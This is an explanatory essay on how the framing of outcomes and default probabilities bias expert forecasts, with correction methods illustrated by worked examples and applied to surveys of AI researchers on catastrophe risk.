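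In the main belief experiment, 500 people recruited online saw two bags of red and blue balls. A computer picked one bag with a known probability and drew between one and five balls from it. Participants then gave the probability that the computer had picked a particular bag. They had all the information they needed, so Enke and Graeber could calculate the correct answer.

On the next screen, participants reported how certain they were that the best possible answer lay within one percentage point of their own. Enke and Graeber subtracted this percentage from 100% to measure cognitive uncertainty. Participants reported some uncertainty for 93% of their answers. The measure was fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.68 when the same person saw the same problem twice. People who were more uncertain also changed their answers more between the two occasions.

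Answers given with more doubt were closer to 50%. When the correct probability rose by 10 points, the average answer rose by 7.1 points with no reported doubt and by only about 5 points with 50% doubt. These slopes correspond to a w of about 0.29 and 0.5 in the linear model. Even people who reported no doubt fell well short of the full adjustment, so a forecaster's confidence is weak evidence that the default has not affected them.

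Enke and Graeber tested whether difficulty causes the pull by randomly giving some participants the same problems with the percentages written as arithmetic expressions. Cognitive uncertainty rose by 48% and the answers moved closer to the middle. This is stronger evidence than the correlation, because the correct answers were the same and only the difficulty changed.

In a separate question closer to forecasting, Enke and Graeber asked 1,000 people for the chance that $100 invested in large American companies would be worth less than a given amount a year later. Compared with historical returns, people with more doubt again gave answers closer to 50%. The same pattern appeared in forecasts of inflation. The participants were members of the public, and past returns are only a rough guide to the right answer for the following year.

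The experiments don't settle the choice between percentage points and odds. Enke and Graeber analysed the bag problems on both scales, and greater doubt went with a weaker response to the evidence on each. The two versions differ most at 0% and 100%, but for the log-odds analysis they recoded those answers as 1% and 99% because certainty has no finite log-odds.

In the bag problems, people had less doubt when the correct answer was near 0% or 100%, so the pull toward one half should weaken there. A linear model with a fixed w could therefore exaggerate the error for rare events. It isn't clear that the pull would also weaken for AI catastrophe. An extreme answer in a bag problem usually follows from strong evidence, but a catastrophe could be very unlikely and still be hard to assess. In the stock market question, people were no less doubtful when the historical probability was extreme.

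### Whether the default moved

Enke and Graeber estimated the default in the bag problems at 52%, but that doesn't show that people start from an ignorance prior. The estimate would be about the same if people worked out some answers and picked the rest at random from across the scale, since random picks average about 50%. Testing problems with ten outcomes should distinguish the two explanations, because the ignorance prior falls to 10% while random picks from the same scale would still average about 50%.

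Enke and Graeber ran this test by raising the number of outcomes from two to ten without changing the correct answers. Their accounts of the results differ. Their working paper, *Cognitive Uncertainty* (2019, revised January 2021), reported that answers shifted in both the bag problems and the choices between lotteries, and that people who were less sure of their answers shifted more. They concluded that the results ruled out random choice and confirmed a default set by the ignorance prior.

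In the 2023 published article, Enke and Graeber report the test in a footnote and call the results "mixed". They accept both random choice and a fixed default as possible interpretations and say they have no general theory of where the default comes from. This version was peer reviewed, so it deserves more weight than the unpublished one. Their work is therefore good evidence that difficulty moves two-way answers toward the middle, but it adds little to the evidence that the middle depends on how the outcomes are divided. That evidence comes mainly from experiments such as those in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*.

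### What knowledge and less noise would change

Fox and Clemen found that the bias shrinks as people know more. This fits some of these accounts better than others, and how well it fits also depends on what "knowing more" means.

| Account | Does knowledge reduce the pull? | Is the average answer unbiased without noise? |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring, linear or log-odds | Only if it makes people adjust further | No |
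| Faulty recall | Only if it makes recall more accurate | Yes |
| Bayesian samplers | Yes, if it brings more samples to mind | Only with unlimited samples |
| Cognitive uncertainty | Yes, if it makes the answer easier to work out | Yes |

Sampling models give the most direct reason why experts would do better, if experts draw more samples. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* makes this link, but for simplicity it also assumes that people draw a fixed number of samples for each probability judgment. Predicting a benefit from expertise therefore requires the added assumption that this number is larger for experts.

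In Costello and Watts's model, by contrast, the expected answer doesn't depend on how many cases a person remembers, so only more accurate recall reduces the bias. Someone who remembers 1,000 days will give steadier answers than someone who remembers 100, but if both misread one day in ten, both will on average give 18% for an event that happened on 10% of days.

In Enke and Graeber's bag problems, participants had all the relevant facts, but their judgments still moved toward 50%. The measure of their doubt was largely unrelated to whether they had a college degree or how they scored on a reasoning test. An AI researcher may know far more than the public about AI systems and find it no easier to turn that knowledge into a probability of catastrophe.

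The last column of the table concerns noise in each person's reasoning. Judgments would equal p if recall were perfect in the faulty-recall account, or if reasoning were exact in the cognitive-uncertainty account. Anchoring would still pull judgments toward one half, because a starting point is not a random error. In the sampling models, the bias comes from the prior people use to compensate for having few samples. Without that prior, the average answer would be correct, but individual answers would vary more, and a person with a single sample could answer only 0% or 100%.

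Averaging many people's answers cancels random differences between forecasters but not a shared pull toward one half, whether the cause is an anchor, faulty recall or too few mental samples.

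## Specialists given different lists of outcomes

Fox and Clemen found that the equal-odds default affects even experts. The first two of their five studies found partition dependence both for separate events and for continuous variables, such as a price or a temperature, which an analyst has to cut into intervals. In the third and fourth, the bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject. The fifth tested leading experts in decision analysis, and the partition also affected their answers.

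### One school, two lists

In one of these studies, Fox and Clemen asked MBA students which business school would come first in the next *Business Week* ranking. One group gave probabilities for six outcomes: Chicago, Harvard, Kellogg, Stanford, Wharton, or none of these. The other group had two outcomes, Wharton or some other school, but the description of the second outcome listed the same four rivals. The median probability for Wharton was 30% with six outcomes and 60% with two.

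The longer list can't have raised or lowered answers by reminding people of overlooked schools, because both groups read the same names.

The difference is too large for the linear model with a fixed weight. The defaults are 1/6 and 1/2, which are 33 points apart, and the answers are 30 points apart, so w would be 0.9. The supported probability would then have to be 150%. Two of the other accounts give possible values:

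| Account | w with two outcomes | w with six outcomes | Implied support for Wharton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, same w for both lists | 0.90 | 0.90 | 150% |
| Log-odds, same w for both lists | 0.78 | 0.78 | 86% |
| Bayesian sampler, in which w grows with the list | 0.50 | 0.75 | 70% |

These figures are rough because they treat the medians of two separate groups as one person's answers. They still show why such a forecast is hard to correct. The 60% answer should become 70% under one account and 86% under another, and the students' answers can't show which account is right.

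### Less bias, but not none

Decision experts, who are skilled with probabilities, still showed the bias, though typically less than other people did. They gave an event a higher total probability when it was split into parts.

Tversky and Koehler (1994) found the effect of splitting in undergraduates. Some put the share of deaths from natural causes at 56% on average. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their averages added up to 67%. A default of equal shares can explain the rise, because it gives natural causes 50% if students think of deaths as natural or unnatural, but 75% if they think of three natural kinds and one unnatural kind.

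Physicians show the same pattern in their own field. In several surveys, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) described a patient's examination and asked physicians for the probabilities of possible diagnoses or courses of the illness. The physicians gave an event a higher total probability when the survey listed its parts separately.

Evidence about other specialists comes from choices, which are harder to interpret than probability estimates. Ding and Feldman describe an experiment by Feng and colleagues in which people chose from job applicants grouped by gender, nationality or university. Their selections varied more on whichever trait defined the groups, and so did those of experienced human resources professionals. People may have wanted variety in that trait because the grouping drew attention to it, without misjudging any probability.

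The effect also seems to persist when people have money at stake and repeat the task. Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues (2013) ran markets in which students traded contracts on basketball and soccer results. One group might trade a single contract that paid if a team won 4 to 11 playoff games, while another group traded two contracts, one for 4 to 7 wins and one for 8 to 11. The two contracts together cost more than the single one, and the difference lasted through the eight weeks of trading. The traders knew which contracts the other groups had, so they had little reason to think the organisers had chosen the intervals to be equally likely.

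None of these specialists were forecasting AI. Physicians see many patients and often learn how an illness turned out, while no AI researcher has seen an existential catastrophe. If physicians are susceptible to the effect despite this experience, AI researchers probably are too, but the effect could be much larger or smaller in AI researchers.

### Learning from frequencies

See, Fox and Rottenstreich (2006) let people learn how often events happened and then asked them for probabilities. Their judgments lay between the observed frequency and the ignorance prior. For example, if an event was one of four possibilities and occurred 10% of the time, answers would tend to fall between 10% and 25%.

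The default also had more influence on people who were less sure of what they had learned. This fits *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* if less confident people have drawn fewer mental samples.

This result doesn't show that confidence is a good sign in an AI forecaster. In the learning experiments, people's confidence was about frequencies they had observed. Nobody has a frequency of AI catastrophe to compare with a forecaster's confidence, which has to come from something else, such as an argument about how advanced AI systems would behave.

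### Asking under several partitions

Since expertise doesn't remove the bias, an analyst might try to cancel it by asking for the same probability in more than one way. The expert could answer the two-way question about AI catastrophe, then the five-way question some time later. The analyst would then show the expert both answers and ask for a single probability the expert is willing to defend.

The last step is necessary because people do not reliably make their answers agree on their own. Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2018) asked about ten flips of a fair coin, for which the correct probabilities are known. Each participant answered under several partitions, in random order and with other questions in between. The chance of getting between 0 and 4 heads is 38%:

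| How the question presented 0 to 4 heads | Equal shares would give |
|---|---|
| As one of 3 outcomes | 33% |
| As two of 5 outcomes | 40% |
| As five of 11 outcomes | 45% |

Participants' average total for 0 to 4 heads rose in the same order. When they judged each of the 11 possible numbers of heads in a separate two-way question, their answers added up to more than 100%.

An expert who sees two conflicting answers knows that something is wrong, but not what the right answer is. Averaging them often fails. In the running example, the evidence supports 2%, and the answers are 11.6% for the two-way list and 5.6% for the five-way list. Their average, 8.6%, is further from 2% than the five-way answer alone. For Wharton, the average of the two medians is 45%, but both workable accounts in the table above put the supported probability higher than either median.

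The analyst could instead solve the linear formula for w and the supported probability, as in the earlier example. Two partitions are just enough to do this, so checking the formula requires a third, and a long list is the most useful. For example, someone who follows the Bayesian sampler with eight samples might answer 11.6% with two outcomes and 8.9% with five. For a list of 20 outcomes, the linear model would then predict 7.6%, while the sampler would predict 4.1%. For a list of three, the predictions would be 10.1% and 10.5%, which would hardly distinguish the two models.

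When experts answer a series of questions, an earlier answer can also become a starting point for the next one. Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, studied experts who gave probabilities online or in a workbook, without an interviewer. In their model, a stated probability is a weighted average of the expert's underlying probability, the equal-shares default and two earlier answers. They applied the model to two sets of expert judgments and found that the amount of bias could depend on the questions' order and whether they appeared on the same page.

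In an invented example, the expert answers the five-way question first and gives 5.6%. If the expert then gives that answer a weight of 0.3 when answering the two-way question, the two-way answer is 9.8% instead of 11.6%. The gap between the answers shrinks from 6 points to 4.2, which makes the expert appear more consistent. But the analyst's correction becomes less accurate, because the analyst now estimates w at 0.14 and calculates a supported probability of 3.3% instead of 2%.

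Giving each list of outcomes to a separate random group of experts avoids carryover between lists but can't correct an individual expert's answer. Prava and colleagues found that anchoring persisted even with a carefully designed questionnaire, and proposed estimating the biases and subtracting them afterwards.

### Letting the expert choose the list

An analyst can also let the expert divide up the outcomes. Before mentioning any probabilities, the analyst asks which outcomes the expert considers when thinking about the future of AI, writes them down and checks that they don't overlap or leave anything out. The expert then gives each one a probability.

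This removes some guesswork, since people don't always use the partition that a question's wording suggests. The analyst can better predict the default from an expert's own list, but the list doesn't remove the default. If one expert lists two outcomes and another lists five, they could give 11.6% and 5.6% on the same evidence, and the analyst might mistake the difference for a disagreement about AI.

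Examples within an outcome can also change the answer, sometimes in the opposite direction from the default. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) found that people gave a probability of 55% to death from "any disease" but 40% to death from pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease, even though the two descriptions cover the same deaths. The unusual examples probably drew attention away from more typical diseases. An expert who describes catastrophe through one exotic scenario may lower their own estimate in the same way.

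A stronger version of the procedure asks the expert to adjust the outcomes until they are equally likely. For next summer's hottest temperature, the expert would choose two temperatures that create three equally likely ranges. The default and the expert's own judgment then both give each range 1/3, so the pull toward the default doesn't distort the answer. Benjamin, Moore and Rabin showed that this holds in a broad class of models, provided that people always state a higher probability for the outcome they believe is more likely.

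A strong default can complicate this procedure by making unequal outcomes look almost equal. If the evidence supports 20%, 40% and 40%, and w is 0.9, the linear model gives 32%, 34% and 34%. Many people would accept these as equal. The procedure is also awkward for rare events. Someone whose evidence supports a 2% chance of catastrophe would have to divide the remaining 98% into 49 parts of 2% each.

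### Interior additivity

Clemen and Ulu, in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, base a correction on the arithmetic of the linear model. The property in the title is easiest to see with two-way questions. Let A be the event that next summer's hottest temperature is below 32°C, and B the event that it is between 32°C and 36°C. For a two-way question the default is 1/2, so:

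judged probability of A = (1 − w) × p(A) + w/2

judged probability of A or B = (1 − w) × (p(A) + p(B)) + w/2

Subtracting the first line from the second gives:

increase from adding B = (1 − w) × p(B)

The default cancels out, so adding B to an event raises the judged probability by the same amount whatever the event was, as additivity requires. This holds only if the starting event is possible and the combined event is not certain. People presumably give an impossible event 0%, without any pull toward one half, so going from an impossible event to B raises the judged probability by (1 − w) × p(B) + w/2.

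That extra w/2 is what the analyst needs. A direct question about B includes it, while the difference between the other two answers does not. An analyst could use this as follows:

1. Ask for the probability that the temperature is below 32°C.
2. Ask separately for the probability that it is below 36°C.
3. Ask separately for the probability that it is between 32°C and 36°C.
4. Subtract the first answer from the second, subtract the result from the third answer, and double what is left to get w.
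5. Subtract w/2 from each answer and divide by 1 − w.

With invented figures and a w of 0.2, the calculation looks like this:

| Question | Supported probability | Two-way answer | Corrected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 32°C | 20% | 26% | (26 − 10) / 0.8 = 20% |
| Below 36°C | 60% | 58% | (58 − 10) / 0.8 = 60% |
| Between 32°C and 36°C | 40% | 42% | (42 − 10) / 0.8 = 40% |

The first two answers differ by 32 points, but the direct answer for the middle range is 42%. The 10-point gap equals w/2, so w is 0.2. The complement check would not have detected this pull toward equal odds.

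Subtracting the 10 points works equally well if the pull comes from something other than an anchor, such as the expert misremembering past summers. Costello and Watts used this same leftover error to measure faulty recall. The correction requires the pull to be linear and equally strong for all three questions.

Clemen and Ulu describe the evidence for their method as preliminary. In their experiment, the corrected probabilities depended little or not at all on how the outcomes were divided. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the probabilities are accurate, since two corrected answers can agree and both be wrong.

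*Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting* (2025) presents a nonlinear model of partition dependence. In this model, a person raises the probability of each outcome to a power, λ, and rescales the results so that they sum to 100%. The answers are accurate when λ is 1 and equal when λ is 0. For a two-way question, the model matches the log-odds formula with w equal to 1 − λ. The paper's main example is a thought experiment about whether the S&P 500, an index of American shares, will finish above 7,000. When λ is between 0 and 1, splitting "below 7,000" into two ranges lowers the probability of "above 7,000".

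Which of the two models is right makes little difference for the temperature questions. With λ at 0.8, the three answers would be 24.8%, 58.0% and 42.0%, and a correction like Clemen and Ulu's would bring the first to 19.5%, close to the supported 20%. The correction does much worse for rare events.

### Lower and upper probabilities

An expert who distrusts a single number can give a range instead, but the partition also affected the ranges in Smithson and Segale's *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*. The linear model can explain this. Suppose someone's evidence supports a range of 1% to 5% for AI catastrophe, and the default has a weight (w) of 0.2 at both ends. The range becomes 10.8% to 14% with the two-way question and 4.8% to 8% with the five-way question. These ranges don't overlap, and both are narrower than the one the evidence supports.

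Ranges did have one advantage over single numbers. When the wording suggested a partition that conflicted with the correct one, some of Smithson and Segale's participants widened their ranges to cover both. In the AI example, that would produce a range of about 5% to 14%, which would show readers that the answer depends on how the person divides the outcomes. The range would still not include the 2% in the earlier example.

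Smithson and Segale found two kinds of effect in their data and described one of them with mixture distributions, which treat the answers as coming from distinct groups of people. The statistics package betareg includes a related data set, *Partition-Primed Probability Judgement Task for Car Dealership*, with 155 single-number judgments by undergraduates at the Australian National University. Some students judged the probability that a customer would trade in a coupe, and others the probability that a customer would buy a car from Carlos, one of four salespeople. The package's example analysis uses this approach, treating answers very close to 1/2 and 1/4 as separate groups. Because the two questions are about different events, the data can't show how a change of partition affects the probability people give to the same event.

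A mixture matters for correction because different groups can have the same average. If the evidence supports 2% and everyone has a w of 0.2, everyone gives 11.6% to the two-way question. If one person in five answers 50% and the others answer 2%, the average is also 11.6%, but the median is 2%. In the second group, subtracting 10 points from every answer would give most people negative probabilities, while the median needs no correction. An analyst therefore needs the individual answers before choosing a correction method.

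### What a two-way question leaves out

All these corrections compare answers, but a two-way question gives only one useful answer because the complement adds no information in the linear model. Interior additivity doesn't apply because it needs at least three mutually exclusive outcomes. The expert can't choose a different list of outcomes without changing the question, and there is no second partition to reconcile with the first.

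An analyst can fix this by dividing catastrophe into parts. For example, the expert could give separate two-way answers for a catastrophe by 2060, a catastrophe between 2061 and 2100, and a catastrophe by 2100. Suppose the evidence supports 1% for each period and 2% in total. The table shows what Clemen and Ulu's kind of correction would do if w is 0.2 and the pull is linear, and what it would do if the pull follows the log-odds formula instead:

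| | Linear pull | Log-odds pull |
|---|---|---|
| Answer for a catastrophe by 2060 | 10.8% | 2.5% |
| Answer for 2061 to 2100 | 10.8% | 2.5% |
| Answer for a catastrophe by 2100 | 11.6% | 4.3% |
| Corrected answer for 2100 | 2% | 3.6% |

The correction removes all of the error if the pull is linear, but less than a third of it otherwise. A second group could answer the five-way question to help show which formula fits better, and a third could answer with a much longer list. Catastrophe would be a single item on both lists.

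Rounding is a more practical problem. An expert with the linear answers above might well round all three to 10%. The analyst would still estimate w at 0.2, but the corrected probability of catastrophe by 2100 would be zero. If the expert rounded to 11%, 11% and 12% instead, the corrected probability would be 2.5%.

Small errors in w matter just as much. For an answer of 11.6%, a w of 0.15 gives a corrected probability of 4.8%, while a w of 0.24 gives a negative one. Since w varied about tenfold across the questions in Ding and Feldman's replication, the analyst would have to estimate it from the same experts, on questions about AI catastrophe, and precisely enough to distinguish 0.15 from 0.24.

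## Pandemic experts and the excess of fifty-fifty answers

In October 2005, as concern about H5N1 bird flu grew, researchers surveyed people about to attend a meeting on pandemic flu. They asked for the probability that, within three years, the virus would spread efficiently between humans, meaning through at least two generations of human infection.

According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty*, an essay by one of the survey's organisers, the public health experts mostly answered around 10%, and a minority gave higher figures. The technology experts, who were there to assess how society could keep running in a pandemic, gave higher probabilities. Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2006) put the median at 15% for the 19 medical experts. The median for the 17 non-medical experts was 60%, according to a press release, Carnegie Mellon University's *U.S.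 Unlikely To Have Enough Vaccines To Stop Avian Flu Pandemic* (2006). It also gives the medians for two other questions:

| Event within three years | Medical experts | Non-medical experts |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient spread between humans | 15% | 60% |
| Enough vaccine in the United States | under 1% | 15% |
| Enough antiviral drugs in the United States | under 1% | 30% |

No H5N1 pandemic followed. The medical experts' median answer of 15% implied an 85% chance that the virus would not spread efficiently, while an answer of 60% implied a 40% chance. The outcome therefore favours the medical experts' median by about two to one, which is weak evidence.

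The non-medical experts' medians are closer to 50% on all three questions, as we would expect if people who know less rely more on the equal-odds default. In the linear model, a person whose evidence supports almost no chance of enough vaccine would answer 15% if w, the weight on the default, were 0.3. But the default can't explain the non-medical experts' answer about the virus. If their evidence had supported 15%, the default could have raised their answer to at most 50%, even with w at 1.

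The essay's preferred explanation, which the survey did not test, is that the technology experts saw how worried the health experts were and assumed the probability must be high. The health experts had good reason to worry about a 10% chance, since they expected the disease to kill about 15% of the people who caught it.

A median also doesn't show how many people answered 50%. The median of 17 ranked answers is the ninth, so up to eight of the non-medical experts could have answered 50% without changing it. If a few people in each group wrote 50% to mean "I don't know", leaving them out would lower the medical experts' median and raise the non-medical experts' median, if it changed them at all. The two groups could therefore have disagreed more than their medians suggest.

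### When people write 50%

The fifty blip is the excess of answers at exactly 50% over the number expected if people gave that answer only when they meant even odds. Researchers can estimate it by asking one group to fill in a blank and a similar group to choose from a scale with numbered options. If 28% of the first group and 10% of the second answer 50%, the estimated excess is 18 percentage points.

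In Fischhoff and De Bruin's two studies, the excess of 50% answers disappeared when people had a scale with explicit options. Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2000), in *Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability*, then studied what makes the excess larger, using a large sample of adolescents and adults. People answered 50% less often when asked about a percentage of a population than when asked about the risk to one person. For example, a researcher could ask what percentage of smokers will develop lung cancer instead of how likely one smoker is to develop it.

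Children, less educated adults and people with weaker number skills were more likely to answer 50%. People were also more likely to give that answer when judging events they felt they had little control over.

These results suggest that AI researchers' education and experience with numbers should make the blip smaller. But an AI catastrophe would be a single event that few of them feel able to control, and there is no population of similar cases to ask about, which should make the blip larger.

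### Giving people a numbered scale

The simplest protocol replaces the blank with a scale from 0% to 100%. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2002) explain that a numerical scale makes people less likely to think in phrases such as "fifty-fifty".

The scale does not give people knowledge they lack. Someone who would have written "fifty-fifty" still has to choose a number, and may choose 20% or 30% for no better reason. Gouret found many uninformative answers at other round numbers, so the blip could disappear without the answers becoming more informative.

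A scale marked in whole percentages also has no option between 0% and 1%, which matters for very unlikely events. One solution is to let people answer "one in X".

### Asking what a 50% answer means

Respondents to the 2008 Health and Retirement Study who answered 50% about the stock market got a follow-up question on whether they meant even odds or were unsure. The analysis of expected returns excluded those who were unsure. Everyone else answered a second probability question, which let analysts estimate each person's expected return and uncertainty about it.

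One difficulty with the follow-up is that both choices can be true. Someone who knows nothing about shares may therefore consider a rise and a fall equally likely, and also be unsure about the chances. Their choice may depend on how willing they are to admit ignorance.

Another problem is that only people who answer 50% get the follow-up. Since at most 70% of the uninformative answers in Gouret's data were 50s, a follow-up like this would have missed at least 30% of them. Bruine de Bruin and Carman avoided this by asking about other answers as well. An AI survey could do the same by adding one more question for each forecast.

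Excluding unsure respondents also changes whose views the results represent. If researchers who are unsure about AI catastrophe work in different fields from those who are confident, the remaining answers describe only part of the profession.

### Rounding in household surveys

Some answers of 50% are rounded from another number. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, examined this rounding in the Health and Retirement Study from 2002 to 2014. Each of the seven survey waves included between 22 and 38 probability questions about health, personal finances and the economy, so a person's answers could reveal a habit of rounding.

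About half of the respondents gave more precise answers near 0% and 100% than in the middle of the scale, while about 5% did the reverse. These findings also appear in the version Giustinelli and colleagues published in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 2022. People with more education and better cognitive scores rounded less.

Giustinelli and colleagues replace each person's answers with ranges, based on how that person tends to round. If someone uses only 0%, 50% and 100%, and always picks the nearest, their 50% could stand for any probability from 25% to 75%. A 50% from someone who often gives answers such as 48% or 53% would stand for a much narrower range.

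Someone who has rounded a forecast of AI catastrophe to 50% in this way still thinks the chance is at least 25%, which is a high estimate, but someone who means "I don't know" may have no estimate at all. Applying the same range to both answers would therefore be misleading.

Giustinelli and colleagues also describe an explanation from other economists. In it, people have a range of probabilities in mind, some more likely than others, and report whichever of 0%, 50% and 100% is closest to the most likely one. Someone who leans toward 30% but is very unsure would answer 50%, so the answer would contain some information as well as doubt.

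Gouret (2017) examined three probability questions from the US Survey of Economic Expectations. On each question, most answers of 50 and many answers at other multiples of ten were so heavily rounded that only a wide range would have been meaningful. This supports replacing answers with ranges, but most AI surveys would need more probability questions before analysts could learn each person's rounding habits.

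### Redistributing the excess

Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2002) proposed two ways to adjust the results of a finished survey that left a blank for the answer and had no follow-up. Both methods estimate how many people would have answered 50% on a numerical scale, then spread the excess 50% answers across other answers. The researchers tested the methods on some of their own earlier data and applied them to judgments from experts in groundwater pollution and bioremediation, the use of living organisms to clean up pollution.

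In an invented sample, 100 experts answer a question about AI catastrophe by filling in a blank, and 28 of them write 50%.

1. A similar group answers on a numerical scale, and 10% of them choose 50%. The analyst therefore expects 10 of the 100 experts to mean even odds.
2. Subtracting 10 from 28 leaves an excess of 18.
3. The other 72 experts gave different answers. The analyst shares out the 18 in proportion to those answers, which raises each count by 18/72, or a quarter.

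| Answer | Experts before | Experts after |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16 | 20 |
| 5% | 20 | 25 |
| 10% | 20 | 25 |
| 20% | 12 | 15 |
| 50% | 28 | 10 |
| 80% | 4 | 5 |

The average falls from 22.8% to 16.0%, while the median stays at 10%. Deleting every 50% answer would lower the average to 12.2% and the median to 7.5%, because it would also remove the answers of the ten experts who meant even odds. Gouret argues that keeping all the 50s biases the results and that deleting them all can discard real information.

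The adjusted average depends heavily on the first step. It would be 13.7% if only 4 experts had meant even odds, and 19.7% if 20 had. An analyst who borrows the number who meant even odds from a survey on another subject, or of less numerate people, could easily be wrong by that much.

The third step assumes that the experts who didn't know would otherwise have answered like their colleagues, which is far from certain. If all 18 would have said 20% when pressed, the average would be 17.4%. Some might have no belief at all, in which case the adjusted figure describes only what the other experts think.

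Redistribution also treats every answer other than 50% as the expert's actual estimate. It corrects the group's distribution without identifying which 18 experts were unsure, so a reader can't know how to interpret any one expert's 50%.

### Forecasts in words and in numbers

Experts may give forecasts in words to avoid false precision, but this can create more confusion. The essay in Issues in Science and Technology describes a US intelligence estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, an intelligence analyst, asked colleagues who had agreed to this wording what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 1-to-4 odds (20%) to 4-to-1 odds (80%).

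Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested how readers interpret such forecasts. In the study, 1,202 members of the public in the United States and Canada read a scenario about 1,000 displaced civilians, in which an intelligence analyst judged it "likely" or "unlikely" that half of them would survive, or that half would die. Some participants saw only the word, some only a range of probabilities, and others both. The ranges came from a NATO standard, in which "unlikely" means 10% to 40% and "likely" means 60% to 90%.

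Participants used a slider to give their best estimate of the probability the analyst had in mind. An answer of 50% was outside both ranges, but it was common among people who saw only words:

| Forecast format | Exactly 50% | 49% to 51% | Within the NATO range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 23.3% | 37.2% | 39.9% |
| Words and numbers | 5.5% | 9.0% | 69.0% |
| Numbers | 2.6% | 5.8% | 69.2% |

When only words were given, the median estimates for "likely" and "unlikely" were both at or very close to 50%. Giving the word with the numerical range was no better than giving the range alone.

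The blip appeared even though respondents used a numerical slider, which ran from 0 to 100 and started at 0. This doesn't contradict Fischhoff and De Bruin's result, because their respondents gave their own probabilities, whereas Mandel and Irwin's had to work out what someone else meant. The scenario mentioned "half" of the civilians, which may also have added to the 50s if some people who saw no other quantity reported that one.

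Participants also gave the lowest and highest probabilities the analyst might have had in mind. People who answered 50% gave narrower ranges on average, although their ranges should have been wider if 50% meant "I don't know". Among those who saw only words and answered about 50%, a quarter gave the same figure for the lowest and highest probability. Mandel and Irwin suggest that some people find it hard to translate words into numbers at all. Asking for a range therefore isn't a reliable way to identify people who don't know.

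Unlike the 2000 study by Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, this experiment found no reliable link between number skills and answers of 50%. An analyst should therefore be cautious about assuming that numerate experts don't overuse 50%.

### The blip and the drift toward one half

Mandel and Irwin also removed the blip by excluding everyone who had answered between 49% and 51%, but some of the pull toward one half remained. Among the remaining people, those who saw only words gave estimates that were on average 12.1 points from 50% in the correct direction, compared with 16.6 points for those who saw only numbers.

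The difference is only just statistically significant. The comparison is also weaker because the removal took out more than a third of the people who saw words but only about 6% of those who saw numbers. The remaining groups may therefore have differed in other ways, even though the original assignment was random.

The blip concerns what people mean by one number, while the drift affects answers across the scale, so correcting one leaves the other in place. Suppose, for illustration, that the evidence supports a 2% chance of AI catastrophe for each of 100 experts. Ten write 50% because they don't know how to answer. The other 90 follow the linear model with w at 0.2 and answer 11.6%. The average depends on which problem the analyst corrects:

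| Correction | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 15.4% |
| Remove the ten "don't know" answers | 11.6% |
| Correct every answer for the drift | 6.8% |
| Remove the ten answers, then correct the rest | 2.0% |

The second row shows the result of a perfect follow-up question. The question would correctly identify the ten people, but the average would still be nearly six times too high because the other 90 would say they had given their real estimate.

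Answers can therefore drift strongly toward 50% even in a survey without an excess at 50%. The public health experts' answers near 10% in the H5N1 survey were not part of the fifty blip, but if w was 0.1, an expert whose evidence supported 5.6% would have answered 10%.

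## Surveys of AI researchers: two outcomes or five

AI researchers have answered both five-way and two-way questions about catastrophe. In the five-way question, they divide 100% among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, so the equal-odds default is 20% each. In the two-way question, they give the probability that AI will cause human extinction or something comparably bad, so the default is 50%.

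The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the five-way question in 2012 and 2013. They asked people to assume that machines would one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, then to divide 100% among five long-run effects on humanity. The worst was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has asked a similar question since 2016 in its surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. The question assumes "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The worst outcome listed is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". From 2022, AI Impacts also asked a two-way question about the probability that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

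| Survey | Replies | Response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 31% |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 21% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 17% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 2,052 | 10% |

AI Impacts published the results of the last survey in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. That count excludes people AI Impacts had invited by mistake. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts sampled from.

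### Five-way answers and equal shares

Müller and Bostrom's results are the closest to equal shares. The average answers, from the best outcome to the worst, were 24%, 28%, 17%, 13% and 18%, all within 8 points of 20%. But an average can be near 20% even if nobody divides the outcomes equally. For example, if one person in five is certain of catastrophe and the rest rule it out, the average probability of catastrophe is 20%.

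The average also combines groups with different estimates. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports that people in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the probability of existential catastrophe at around 20%, while technical AI researchers put it at around 7%. The first figure matches an equal share among five outcomes, but people who had thought about the risk and were worried could also have given it.

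Low answers are more informative because they limit how strong the default can be. In the linear model, a default with weight w adds w × 20% to every outcome in the five-way question, so someone who gives an outcome 5% can't have a w above 0.25.

In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, the median answers were 20% for "extremely good", 25% for "on balance good", 10% for "on balance bad" and 5% for "extremely bad". The medians for the good outcomes are close to an equal share of 20%, while those for the bad outcomes are well below it. At least half of the researchers gave "extremely bad" 5% or less, so their w was at most 0.25. The median for this outcome was again 5% in 2022 and 2023. Zhang and colleagues asked researchers a similar question in 2019 and found a median of 2%, so w was at most 0.1 for at least half of that group.

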